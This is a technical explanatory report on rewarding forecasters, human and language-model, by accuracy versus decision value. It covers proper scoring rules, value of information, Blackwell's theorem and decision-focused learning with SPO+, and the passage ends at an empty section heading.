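# Rewarding forecasts for their usefulness to decisions instead of their accuracy

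## Forecasts, scores and decisions

A forecast is a stated probability or predicted quantity for something not yet known, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or an overnight low of minus two degrees. Weather services and economists have long issued forecasts, and language models now do too. Anyone who pays a forecaster, or trains a model to act as one, has to decide what to reward. They usually reward accuracy, which they measure by comparing the forecast with the outcome. They could instead reward the forecaster according to how well a decision based on the forecast turned out. This report is about how that second kind of reward affects forecasters, both human and machine.

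Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the greatest objections was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful. A forecaster facing this conflict could ignore the grades or aim for a high score, which might mean forecasting something other than what he thought would happen.

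Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, later distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between the forecast and the outcome. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast in their decisions. An accuracy reward depends on quality, while a decision reward, which equals the payoff of the decision made from the forecast, depends on value. Consistency can't be rewarded directly, because an outsider sees the forecast and the outcome but not the judgment, so any incentive for honesty has to come from rewarding something else.

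### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A natural first requirement for a forecaster is calibration, meaning that her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It should rain on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability she uses. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) point out in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* that a user can therefore safely treat calibrated forecasts as probabilities.

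But calibration is easy to achieve. Suppose that frost comes to a valley on one spring night in ten. A forecaster who says 10% every evening, without looking at a thermometer, is calibrated. Her colleague studies the instruments and says 40% on a quarter of the evenings and 0% on the rest. If frost follows on 40% of the first group and on none of the second, the colleague is calibrated too. Both would get full marks on a test of calibration, although the colleague has told people much more about when to expect frost.

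Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the first kind of forecast "calibrated by construction" but add that it often lacks sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. In their view, a good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Brier had made much the same point with a table of rain forecasts. He wrote that a good fit between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are unless one also knows how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

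Rewarding calibration directly would make matters worse. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always states the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) gets a lower calibration error than an honest one on every previously known measure. One such measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. An honest forecaster who uses many different probabilities states each one on only a few nights, and the observed frequency over three or four nights will differ from the stated probability by chance alone. The constant forecaster states the same probability all season, so chance has less effect on the observed frequency.

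### Scores under which honesty pays

Counting correct calls is also an inadequate way to score forecasts, because it does not penalize overconfidence. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 1. Both think the event is more likely than not, so both are right 60% of the time and score the same, even though Bob's certainty was unjustified.

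The Brier score tells them apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and the score for a series of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on three out of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. On the single-number version, these scores are 0.21 and roughly 0.10. Comparison with a constant forecast is still standard practice. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares language models with the base rate, since a low score by itself may show only that the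 event was rare.

To turn the score into a reward, put a minus sign in front of it. Now suppose that a forecaster believes the probability of frost to be *q*, and consider what she can expect to earn if she reports *p*:

expected reward = −[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]

= −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)

Her report appears only in the first term of the second line. That term is zero when *p* equals *q* and negative otherwise, so her expected score is highest when she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance of frost is 0.3, her expected score is −0.21 if she reports 0.3, −0.22 if she reports 0.2, and −0.30 if she reports 0.

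The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), does not depend on the report. It shrinks only when she learns enough to move her belief towards 0 or 1. The Brier score therefore rewards information as well as honesty, and it distinguishes the two frost forecasters, which calibration could not do. The one who says 10% every evening scores −0.09 on average. Her colleague averages −0.24 on a quarter of the evenings and scores 0 on the others, for an overall average of −0.06.

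The other widely used score is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Honest forecasts maximise its expected value too, but it penalises misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives frost a 90% chance and there is none, she scores ln 0.1, about −2.3. If she had said 99%, she would score about −4.6, and at 100% her score would be negative infinity. The Brier penalties for the same three forecasts are 0.81, 0.98 and 1. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss used to train current large language models. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text is therefore already a forecaster rewarded for accuracy.

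Scores of this kind are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if only the true belief does. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. The linear score, for example, awards the forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of frost expects a linear score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports honestly, and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of frost.

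The word "strictly" matters because a rule that is only proper may not give forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the reward is 1 if the outcome the forecast called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. This rule is proper, because no other report has a higher expected reward than an honest one. It isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects the same reward from reporting 0.3, 0.1 or 0.45, and so has no incentive to report 0.3 in particular.

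All of this supposes a forecaster who cares about her expected score and nothing else, and whose forecast leaves the outcome alone.

### The grower and the frost

Consider a fruit grower on a cold spring evening. He can protect the crop overnight, with sprinklers for instance, at a cost of 20. If he does nothing and frost comes, he loses fruit worth 100. Protection, for simplicity, always works. His payoffs are these:

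| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | −20 | −20 |
| Do not protect | −100 | 0 |

Economists and meteorologists have used this table for decades. Lazo (2004), in *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, prints it with letters in place of numbers and credits it to Nelson and Winter. The grower also has real counterparts. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's chapter *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring* describes the apple, pear and peach orchards of the Yakima Valley in Washington State, where freezes often strike while the trees are budding, flowering or setting fruit. For several decades the US National Weather Service issued special frost forecasts to fruit growers. When it dropped the service in the late 1980s, large growers hired private forecasters and groups of farmers hired them jointly, so they had to decide how to pay a frost forecaster.

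Protecting costs the grower 20 whatever the weather. With a forecast of *p*, not protecting costs him 100 with probability *p*, or 100*p* on average. He should therefore protect when 100*p* is more than 20, which means when *p* is above 0.2. This is his decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. At 15% he should leave the sprinklers off, since the expected loss of 15 is less than the cost of protection, and at 25% he should turn them on. At exactly 20% the two choices have the same expected cost.

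The rule is to protect when the probability of frost exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits it to Thompson and Brier (1955). The threshold depends on the user, not the weather, so a neighbour who can protect for 5 should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. This is a good reason to give forecasts as probabilities. A forecaster limited to "frost" or "no frost" will normally name the likelier of the two, which, as Carter observes, amounts to assuming that every user has a threshold of one half. On a night with a 40% chance of frost, the grower would hear "no frost", leave the sprinklers off and face an expected loss of 40, twice the cost of protection.

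The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is taken at face value. As the forecast changes, the best response changes in jumps. Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who gains 1 if the choice suits the weather and nothing otherwise. Her threshold is a 50% chance of rain, so she leaves the umbrella at home on a forecast of 49.99% and takes it on a forecast of 50.01%. Her choice is the same for every forecast between 51% and 99%.

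*Value of Weather Information*, a descriptive study of orchardists' frost decisions, found that real growers use not only the forecast but also temperature and dew-point readings taken after it comes out, and that they decide several times during a night. Carter notes that a user with little capital, who could not survive a run of bad nights, may sensibly depart from the rule by protecting more often than is best on average over the long run. The example of the grower with the threshold of 0.2 leaves out these complications and assumes that he hears one number, believes it and acts on it once.

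### Two rewards for one forecaster

Suppose the grower now hires a forecaster and has to write her contract. Under an accuracy reward she receives the negative of the Brier score for each night. Under a decision reward she receives whatever the grower's decision brought him. For a few possible forecasts, the two contracts pay as follows:

| Forecast of frost | Grower's best response | Accuracy reward: frost | Accuracy reward: no frost | Decision reward: frost | Decision reward: no frost |
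|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do not protect | −0.90 | −0.00 | −100 | 0 |
| 15% | Do not protect | −0.72 | −0.02 | −100 | 0 |
| 25% | Protect | −0.56 | −0.06 | −20 | −20 |
| 90% | Protect | −0.01 | −0.81 | −20 | −20 |

The two rewards are in different units, so only the pattern down each column matters. The accuracy reward changes with every change in the forecast, while the decision reward changes only once, between 15% and 25%, where the grower's action changes.

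The case for the decision reward starts from that jump. Suppose the true chance of frost is 25%. If the forecaster reports 15%, her expected accuracy reward falls by only 0.01, but the grower leaves his crop exposed and his expected loss rises from 20 to 25. If she reports 90%, her expected accuracy reward falls by 0.42, but the grower's expected loss stays at 20 because he would protect the crop at either 25% or 90%. The Brier score penalizes the harmless error about forty times as much as the harmful one. Because it doesn't account for which errors harm the grower, a forecaster with limited time, or a model with limited capacity, may use it on distinctions that don't help him decide. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, describes economic benefit in actual use as arguably "the ultimate measure" of a forecast's utility, which seems right as a statement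 of what forecasts are for.

The accuracy reward has practical advantages. One can calculate it from the forecasts and the weather alone, without knowing anything about sprinklers or fruit prices. It suits the neighbour with the threshold of 5% as well as the grower with the threshold of 20%. It is also strictly proper, which means that the forecaster maximises her expected reward only by reporting the probability she believes. The decision reward lacks this property because it doesn't penalise errors that change no action. If she believes the chance of frost is 25%, she can report 25% or 90% and expect the same reward.

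Testers of language models already use both kinds of measure. Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, grades a model's forecasts of real events by their Brier score, their calibration error, and the money a simple bettor would make from them on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The bettor puts one dollar on "yes" or "no", whichever is the better buy according to the forecast. If "yes" costs $0.80 and "no" costs $0.20, the bettor buys "yes" on any forecast above 0.80. The market price is the threshold for the bet, as 0.2 was for the grower's decision, so forecasts of 0.81 and 0.99 lead to the same bet and the same return.

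Hartline and colleagues treat the payoff of a user who best responds to a forecast as a proper scoring rule. A forecaster rewarded with that payoff therefore cannot raise her expected reward by misreporting, though many dishonest reports may earn her the same expected reward as an honest one.

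## How much a forecast is worth to a decision

A decision reward passes on to the forecaster the gain or loss her forecast brings the user. The value of information measures how large that gain can be on average. It is the expected gain from deciding with a signal, such as a forecast, rather than without it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966, and Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* to study people who take advice from AI systems. They subtract the lowest average loss a user could achieve with the signal from the lowest she could achieve without it. The difference is never negative, because the user can always ignore the signal.

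### What the grower gains

In a colder valley, where frost comes on 30% of nights, the same grower would still pay 20 to protect the crop and lose 100 if frost hit it unprotected. With no forecast, he would protect it every night, because leaving it exposed would cost him 30 a night on average.

Now he hires Ruth, a calibrated forecaster who says 50% on half the nights and 10% on the other half. When she says 50%, he protects and pays 20. When she says 10%, he leaves the sprinklers off and loses 10 on average. His mean cost falls from 20 to 15, so Ruth's forecast is worth 5 a night. All of that value comes from the 10% nights, because he would have protected on the 50% nights anyway. A perfect forecast would let him protect only on frosty nights, at a mean cost of 6. It would be worth 14 a night, the most any frost forecast can be worth to him.

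Protection costs another grower in the valley 70. His threshold is 70%, so without a forecast he never protects and loses 30 a night on average. Ruth's forecasts never rise above 50%, so he still never protects, and they are worth nothing to him. Perfect foresight would be worth 9.

The value of a forecast also depends on what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues call the gain over the user's own knowledge the marginal value of the signal, and they show that it can be any multiple of the signal's value on its own, from zero upwards. It is zero if Ruth relies on a thermometer that the grower has already read. It can also exceed the signal's value on its own. For example, a grower whose protection costs 60 might hire both Ruth and a second forecaster who is equally good but whose errors are independent of hers. Neither forecaster is worth anything to him alone, because neither ever gives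 a probability of frost above 50%. But each forecast of 50% raises the odds of frost by a factor of 7/3, so one raises them from 3:7 to 1:1 and two raise them to 7:3, or 70%. Both forecasters say 50% on about 30% of nights. Protecting on those nights saves him 10 on average, so the pair is worth about 3 a night.

### When one forecaster is better for everyone

Omar also forecasts frost in the valley. He is calibrated too, but he says 90% on one night in ten and about 23% on the rest. The table shows how much each forecast is worth per night to growers with different protection costs.

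| Cost of protection | Decision threshold | Ruth | Omar | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| 30 | 30% | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| 40 | 40% | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 70 | 70% | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Both forecasts are worth most to the grower with a threshold of 30%, who has no reason to prefer either action without a forecast. Growers with thresholds below 40% do at least as well with Ruth's forecasts as with Omar's, and the reverse is true above 40%. Which of them is the better forecaster therefore depends on the decision.

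Sometimes one person's forecasts are worth at least as much as another's in every decision, whatever the costs. Suppose Ruth's assistant passes on her forecasts, but on one night in four, chosen at random, he swaps "10%" and "50%". A listener who knows this should treat the assistant's "50%" as 40% and his "10%" as 20%. Anyone who hears Ruth directly could scramble her forecasts in the same way and then act as they would have on the assistant's, so her forecasts can't be worth less than his.

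Statisticians call such a scrambled signal a garbling of the original. The converse is the surprising part of Blackwell's theorem. If one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two possible states of the world, such as frost and no frost, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein extended the result, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the remaining restriction to signals with finitely many values.

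QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture for economics students, explains that for a yes-or-no event it is enough to compare the two signals at every threshold from 0 to 1. Considering more complicated decisions wouldn't change the result. For a ranking to be possible, either Ruth's or Omar's column would have to be at least as high as the other in every row of a complete table. If the columns cross even once, neither forecaster can be ranked above the other. Forecasters who rely on different evidence will usually be better at different thresholds, so most pairs can't be ranked this way.

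### Why the decision reward is proper

Write *u*(*a*, *o*) for the user's payoff from action *a* when the outcome is *o*, and *a*\*(*p*) for his best response to a forecast of *p*. The decision reward is then *u*(*a*\*(*p*), *o*). If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, and E*q* stands for the average under that belief, then for every report *p*:

E*q*[*u*(*a*\*(*q*), *o*)] = max over *a* of E*q*[*u*(*a*, *o*)] ≥ E*q*[*u*(*a*\*(*p*), *o*)]

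The left side is what she expects from an honest report, and the right side is what she expects from any other. An honest report leads the user to the action she expects to be best, so a false one may lead him to an equally good action but not a better one. This is enough to make the score proper, but not strictly proper. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) remark in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* that propriety follows almost immediately from the optimisation, and that the literature usually mentions it only in passing.

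Propriety concerns what Ruth reports once she has formed a belief. The decision reward also gives her a reason to gather information that improves the decision. Suppose she starts with only the 30% base rate and can rent a sensor for 3 a night that would let her give her forecasts of 50% and 10%. If she receives the payoff of the grower whose protection costs 20, the sensor brings her an extra 5 a night before rent, so she rents it. If she receives the payoff of the grower whose protection costs 70, it brings her nothing extra, so she does not. A reward of minus 100 times the Brier score would pay her an extra 4 a night with the sensor, so she would rent it for either grower. According to *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, a decision maker can use a strictly proper score to make an expert gather the right amount of information, but needs to know a lot about the expert's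 costs to do so.

### Every proper score is a mixture of decisions

Every decision gives rise to a proper score, and in one sense every proper score also comes from a decision, because we can treat the report as the action and the score as the payoff. Hartline and colleagues state this correspondence for all bounded proper scores and decisions with bounded payoffs. But we learn little about what a score rewards from a decision that consists of writing down a number.

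For yes-or-no events, Schervish (1989) showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* that every proper score, apart from some technical exceptions, is a weighted mixture of threshold decisions like the grower's. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues, which Schervish generalised.

The result is easier to see on a graph of the reward an honest forecaster expects against her belief. For a forecaster paid by the original grower, the line slopes down from 0 to −20 as the probability of frost rises from 0 to 20%, then stays flat, so its only bend is at the decision threshold. Savage showed in 1971 that every proper score has a curve of this kind, which may bend upwards but never downwards. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes his characterisation and Schervish's as essentially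 equivalent. The amount of bend at each probability is the weight the score puts on decisions with that threshold.

Decisions with more than two actions work the same way. Suppose the grower can also run fans, which cost 8 and reduce the loss from a frost from 100 to 40. The fans save 60, so they are worth running when the probability of frost is above about 13%. Full protection costs a further 12 and saves the remaining 40, so it is worth buying above 30%. His curve has two bends, and a forecaster paid by him has the same incentives as one paid by two growers who each choose between two actions, with those thresholds and stakes. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that every decision about a yes-or-no event can be broken down into two-action decisions like these.

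The Brier score is the simplest case to derive. The derivation starts from the grower's regret, which is the payoff of the best available decision minus the payoff of the decision he made. If he protects and no frost comes, his regret is the 20 he spent on protection. If he doesn't protect and frost comes, he loses 100 when protection would have cost 20, so his regret is 80. As fractions of the 100 at stake, his regret is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. In general, a user with threshold *t* has a regret of *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss.

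Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, builds up the score from these charges. Imagine a crowd of growers with equal stakes and with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, all of whom hear the forecast *p*. Those with thresholds below *p* protect and the others do not. If there is no frost, everyone who protected has raised a false alarm:

average regret = ∫₀ᵖ *t* d*t* = *p*²/2

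If there is frost, everyone who did not protect has suffered a miss:

average regret = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)²/2

These are the Brier scores for the two possible outcomes, each divided by 2. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses penalties of 2*t* and 2(1 − *t*) instead, which gives the full Brier score.

The Brier score counts growers with every threshold, not just the original grower. This is why, when the true chance of frost was 25%, it penalised a report of 90% more heavily than one of 15%, although only the 15% report harmed the original grower. The 90% report would have misled every grower with a threshold between 25% and 90%, while the 15% report would have misled only those with thresholds between 15% and 25%.

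The average Brier score also doesn't distinguish Ruth's forecasts from Omar's. Both score 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%. Averaged over all thresholds, each forecaster's forecasts are worth exactly 2 a night per grower. But the grower whose threshold is 20% would pay up to 5 for Ruth's forecasts and nothing for Omar's.

### Choosing a score means choosing which decisions count

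Other scores come from crowds with other thresholds. The logarithmic score has weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). The regret is then −ln *p* when there is frost and −ln(1 − *p*), the integral of 1/(1 − *t*) from 0 to *p*, when there is none. The weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so a forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinitely bad score. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Levinstein gives the weights for this score too.

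| Score | Weight on threshold *t* | Weight at 1% compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | the same |
| Logarithmic | 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) | about 25 times as much |
| Spherical | 1/(2*t*² − 2*t* + 1)^(3/2) | about a third as much |
| Original grower's decision reward | all at 20% | none at either |

Levinstein considers a person who knows she will have to act on her beliefs but doesn't yet know how. For her, the weight on each threshold is the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. If she can't rule out any range of thresholds, she should judge her beliefs by a strictly proper score. The right score depends on the subject. For rain, the decisions that matter have thresholds near the middle of the probability range, so the spherical score is a fair approximation. For a house fire, the difference between a probability of 1% and one of 0.01%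 matters a great deal when buying insurance, which favours something like the logarithmic score. Even that is not a perfect fit, since no real decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the logarithmic score as giving more weight to rare decisions with serious consequences. That seems right for events such as house fires, where an unlikely loss is much larger than the cost of guarding against it. However, the score gives the same extra weight to decisions where people need to be nearly certain before they act.

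The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Ruth and Omar tie on the Brier score, but Ruth does better on the logarithmic score, averaging −0.509 to Omar's −0.521. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* reports a real case in which the two scores disagree about which of two solar-flare forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, is better. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasters' probabilities, checks the theory numerically for one method, simple averaging. It computes the method's shortfall in a betting game against a bettor with ideal probabilities, and separately adds up the excess costs at every threshold with the logarithmic weights. Both calculations give 0.0891 bits per round.

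Someone who knows roughly which decisions a forecast will serve can give more weight to the thresholds that matter for those decisions. For example, if most of the growers in a valley have low thresholds, a suitable weight for each threshold *t* is 2(1 − *t*). A forecaster who says 0% before a frost then loses 2/3, and one who says 100% before a mild night loses 1/3. The score is still strictly proper despite the unequal penalties, because the weight is positive at every threshold below 1. Ruth would beat Omar on this score, but he would beat her if the weights were 2*t*.

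*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes scores of this kind for medical risk models, where missing a disease and treating a healthy patient rarely do equal harm. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes them for AI agents that state the probability of completing a task. It weights each threshold *t* in proportion to *t*^(α−1)(1 − *t*)^(β−1), so α and β control how much the low and high thresholds count. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score.

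A measure can also imply weights that nobody would have chosen. The area under the ROC curve is a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts the statistician David Hand's finding that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure amounts to averaging over a particular and undesirable mixture of costs.

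Scores for forecasts of quantities can be adjusted in the same way. If Ruth gives probabilities for the whole range of overnight temperatures, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores of her forecasts that the low will be at or below each temperature. A weighted version counts some temperatures more, such as those at which blossom begins to die, and is strictly proper as long as every temperature has some weight. Shahroudi and colleagues train a neural network to find weights that make the score track the results of a user's decisions, since carrying out the decision problem for every candidate forecast can take a lot of time and resources. The match can't always be perfect. For example, they show that no order-preserving rescaling turns the logarithmic score into the continuous ranked probability score.

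### Measuring information by its use

Frankel and Kamenica apply the same reasoning to single pieces of news. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision. In a decision with one threshold, news has value only if it moves the user's belief across the threshold. Its value is then the distance between the new belief and the threshold, multiplied by the stakes. When Ruth says 10%, the original grower's belief falls from 30% to 10%, which is 10 percentage points past his threshold, so with 100 at stake the news is worth 10. When she says 50%, the news is worth nothing. The average is therefore 5, as before.

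Frankel and Kamenica define uncertainty in a similar way, as the amount a user expects to lose by not knowing the outcome. For the grower, this is 14 before he hears Ruth's forecast and 9 on average afterwards. The reduction of 5 equals the value of her forecast, and they prove that the average reduction in uncertainty always equals the forecast's value if both are measured for the same decision. A measure of uncertainty is valid if it is zero when the user is certain and no signal can raise it on average. Entropy, the standard measure in information theory, meets both conditions. It corresponds to the decision of what forecast to report when the report earns the logarithmic score.

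Some natural measures do not qualify, and paying a forecaster by them can reward delay. One is the distance that the news moves the user's belief. Ruth's forecast moves it by 20 percentage points, from 30% to either 50% or 10%. Learning the outcome then moves it by another 34 points on average, for a total of 54. Revealing the outcome straight away would move it by only 42 points on average. A seller who already knew the outcome and was paid by distance would therefore earn more by releasing a partial forecast first. If the payment is the square of the distance, both routes have an expected total of 0.21. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a non-negative payment that is zero when beliefs don't change never rewards delay if, and only if, it is a valid measure of information.

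### When the proof applies

The one-line proof that the decision reward is proper assumes, among other things, that the user chooses the best action given the forecast. Suppose the grower whose protection costs 60 reads the same thermometer as Ruth. When it points to a 50% chance of frost, she tells him 50%, but he mistakes this for independent confirmation and concludes that the chance is 70%. He then pays 60 to avoid an expected loss of 50. This happens on half the nights, so honest forecasts raise his mean cost from 30 to 35. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and show that it can make an informative signal harmful. If Ruth receives his payoff, she would do better on those nights to say 10%, because he would then leave the sprinklers off.

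The forecast must also not affect the outcome. Levinstein assumes that neither a person's beliefs nor her actions change the probability of the event, which is reasonable for frost but not for a bank run. The forecast must not determine which outcomes count towards the reward either. A thermometer records frost whether or not the grower protects his crop, but a bank that turns down an applicant because of a forecast never finds out whether he would have repaid the loan.

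Finally, the reward has to be based on the payoff that the user is trying to maximise. If a sprinkler company pays Ruth a commission for every night the grower protects, she does best by always giving the original grower a forecast above 20%, even on nights when she believes the chance of frost is 10%.

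## How a model is trained through the decision it serves

A developer who knows which decision a forecast is for can build the decision reward into the forecasting model's training. This approach, called decision-focused learning, trains the model to reduce the regret of the decisions computed from its predictions. Most of the research concerns models that predict several quantities at once, such as travel times or prices, and pass them to an optimiser, a program that finds the best decision the constraints allow.

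Suppose the fruit grower has to send a lorry to market by one of two roads. For each day in his records, training goes through the same steps:

1. The model receives the features of the day, such as the weather and the hour of departure.
2. It predicts the travel time on each road.
3. The optimiser picks the road with the shorter predicted time.
4. The developer looks up how long each road really took.
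5. The regret is the time on the chosen road minus the time on the quicker one.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the regret.

Write *c* for the true costs, *ĉ* for the predicted costs, and *w*(*c*) for the best decision when the costs are *c*. The regret is then

regret = *c*·*w*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*w*(*c*)

where the dot means multiplying each cost by the amount of it the decision incurs and adding up. Step 4 needs travel times for both roads, including the one the lorry did not take. Liu (2026), in a tutorial called *Decision-Focused Learning*, lists costs that nobody fully observes among the obstacles to this kind of training.

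The usual alternative is to fit the predictions first, typically by minimising their squared error, and to use the optimiser only after training. Perfect predictions would lead to perfect decisions, so the choice of method matters only because models make errors. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) illustrates the difference with two roads and 20 records. The true travel times are curved functions of a single feature, but the model is limited to one straight line for each road. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the slower road for a range of feature values. Lines trained on regret fit the data very poorly, but they cross in the right place and give the correct choice for all 20 records.

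One could also train a network to output decisions instead of predictions. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, tried this for scheduling electricity generation. Their network could not learn the limits on how fast generation may change from hour to hour. An optimiser enforces such limits, which is a good reason to keep it in the pipeline.

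### Why the gradient vanishes

Neural networks are trained using the gradient of a loss, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss is regret, the gradient is a product of three factors: how the regret changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the predictions, and how the predictions change with the parameters.

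Training by gradient is difficult here because a small change in a prediction often leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the valley road really takes 20 minutes and the hill road 30, but the model predicts 28 for the valley and 25 for the hill. The lorry takes the hill road and loses 10 minutes, which is the regret. If the model predicted 27.9 for the valley road, the lorry would still take the hill road and lose 10 minutes. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the model. The regret changes only when the valley prediction falls below 25, and then it drops to zero at once.

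| Predicted time: valley, hill | Road chosen | Squared error | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 25 | Hill | 89 | 10 | 16 |
| 26, 25 | Hill | 61 | 10 | 12 |
| 24, 25 | Valley | 41 | 0 | 8 |
| 20, 25 | Valley | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 40, 50 | Valley | 800 | 0 | 0 |

Ties cause a smaller problem. If the model predicted the same time for both roads and the developer resolved ties in the model's favour, it would have zero regret every day without learning anything. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the optimiser breaks ties by choosing the road that turns out to be slower.

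### Replacing the regret with a smoother loss

The last column of the table is Elmachtoub and Grigas's solution, a substitute loss called SPO+ (SPO stands for "smart predict, then optimise"):

SPO+ = max over *w* of [(*c* − 2*ĉ*)·*w*] + 2*ĉ*·*w*(*c*) − *c*·*w*(*c*)

In the two-road example, if the valley road is really 10 minutes quicker and the model predicts that it is quicker by *x* minutes, the loss simplifies to 10 − 2*x* or zero, whichever is larger. The loss is never less than the regret, and it falls steadily as the predictions improve, while the regret drops all at once. It reaches zero when the model predicts that the valley road is 5 minutes quicker, half the true difference.

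Elmachtoub and Grigas also give a simple formula for a gradient (strictly a subgradient, since the loss has corners):

2[*w*(*c*) − *w*(2*ĉ* − *c*)]

The costs 2*ĉ* − *c* are the prediction with its error doubled. If the model predicts 28 for the valley road and 25 for the hill road, these costs are 36 and 20. The optimiser would then send the lorry over the hill, although the valley road is the best choice. The gradient is therefore +2 for the valley road and −2 for the hill road, so training lowers the valley prediction and raises the hill prediction. Training stops once the optimiser would choose correctly even with the error doubled.

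A substitute is useful only if lowering it also lowers the regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the expected regret, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any relationship. The main conditions are that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on how large the excess regret can be when the excess SPO+ loss is small.

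Travel times are often not symmetric, and SPO+ can then favour the wrong road. Suppose that, on days with the same features, the valley road is 10 minutes quicker three times out of four and 40 minutes slower the fourth time, because of a jam. The hill road is then 2.5 minutes quicker on average. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that the valley road is quicker by 5 minutes, so the lorry takes the road that is slower on average. Squared error would lead to the hill road, because its best prediction is the average. When the conditions do hold, squared error has the same guarantee as SPO+, so the case for SPO+ depends on how it performs with imperfect models.

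Developers can also learn a substitute loss from examples. Silvestri, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a method by Shah and colleagues that randomly perturbs the true costs in each training case, runs the optimiser on each perturbed version, and fits a convex curve to the resulting regrets. The curve might be a quadratic, (*ĉ* − *c*)ᵀ*Q*(*ĉ* − *c*), with the matrix *Q* chosen to fit the regrets. The model then trains on these curves without calling the optimiser again. A later version, according to Liu, learns to produce the curve from the features, so that cases can share information. The curve's fixed shape is a weakness, because a quadratic would penalise a model for exaggerating the valley road's lead, which does the grower no harm. Silvestri and colleagues also warn that the best prediction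 under a learned loss may not be the best under the true one.

### Adding noise to the predictions

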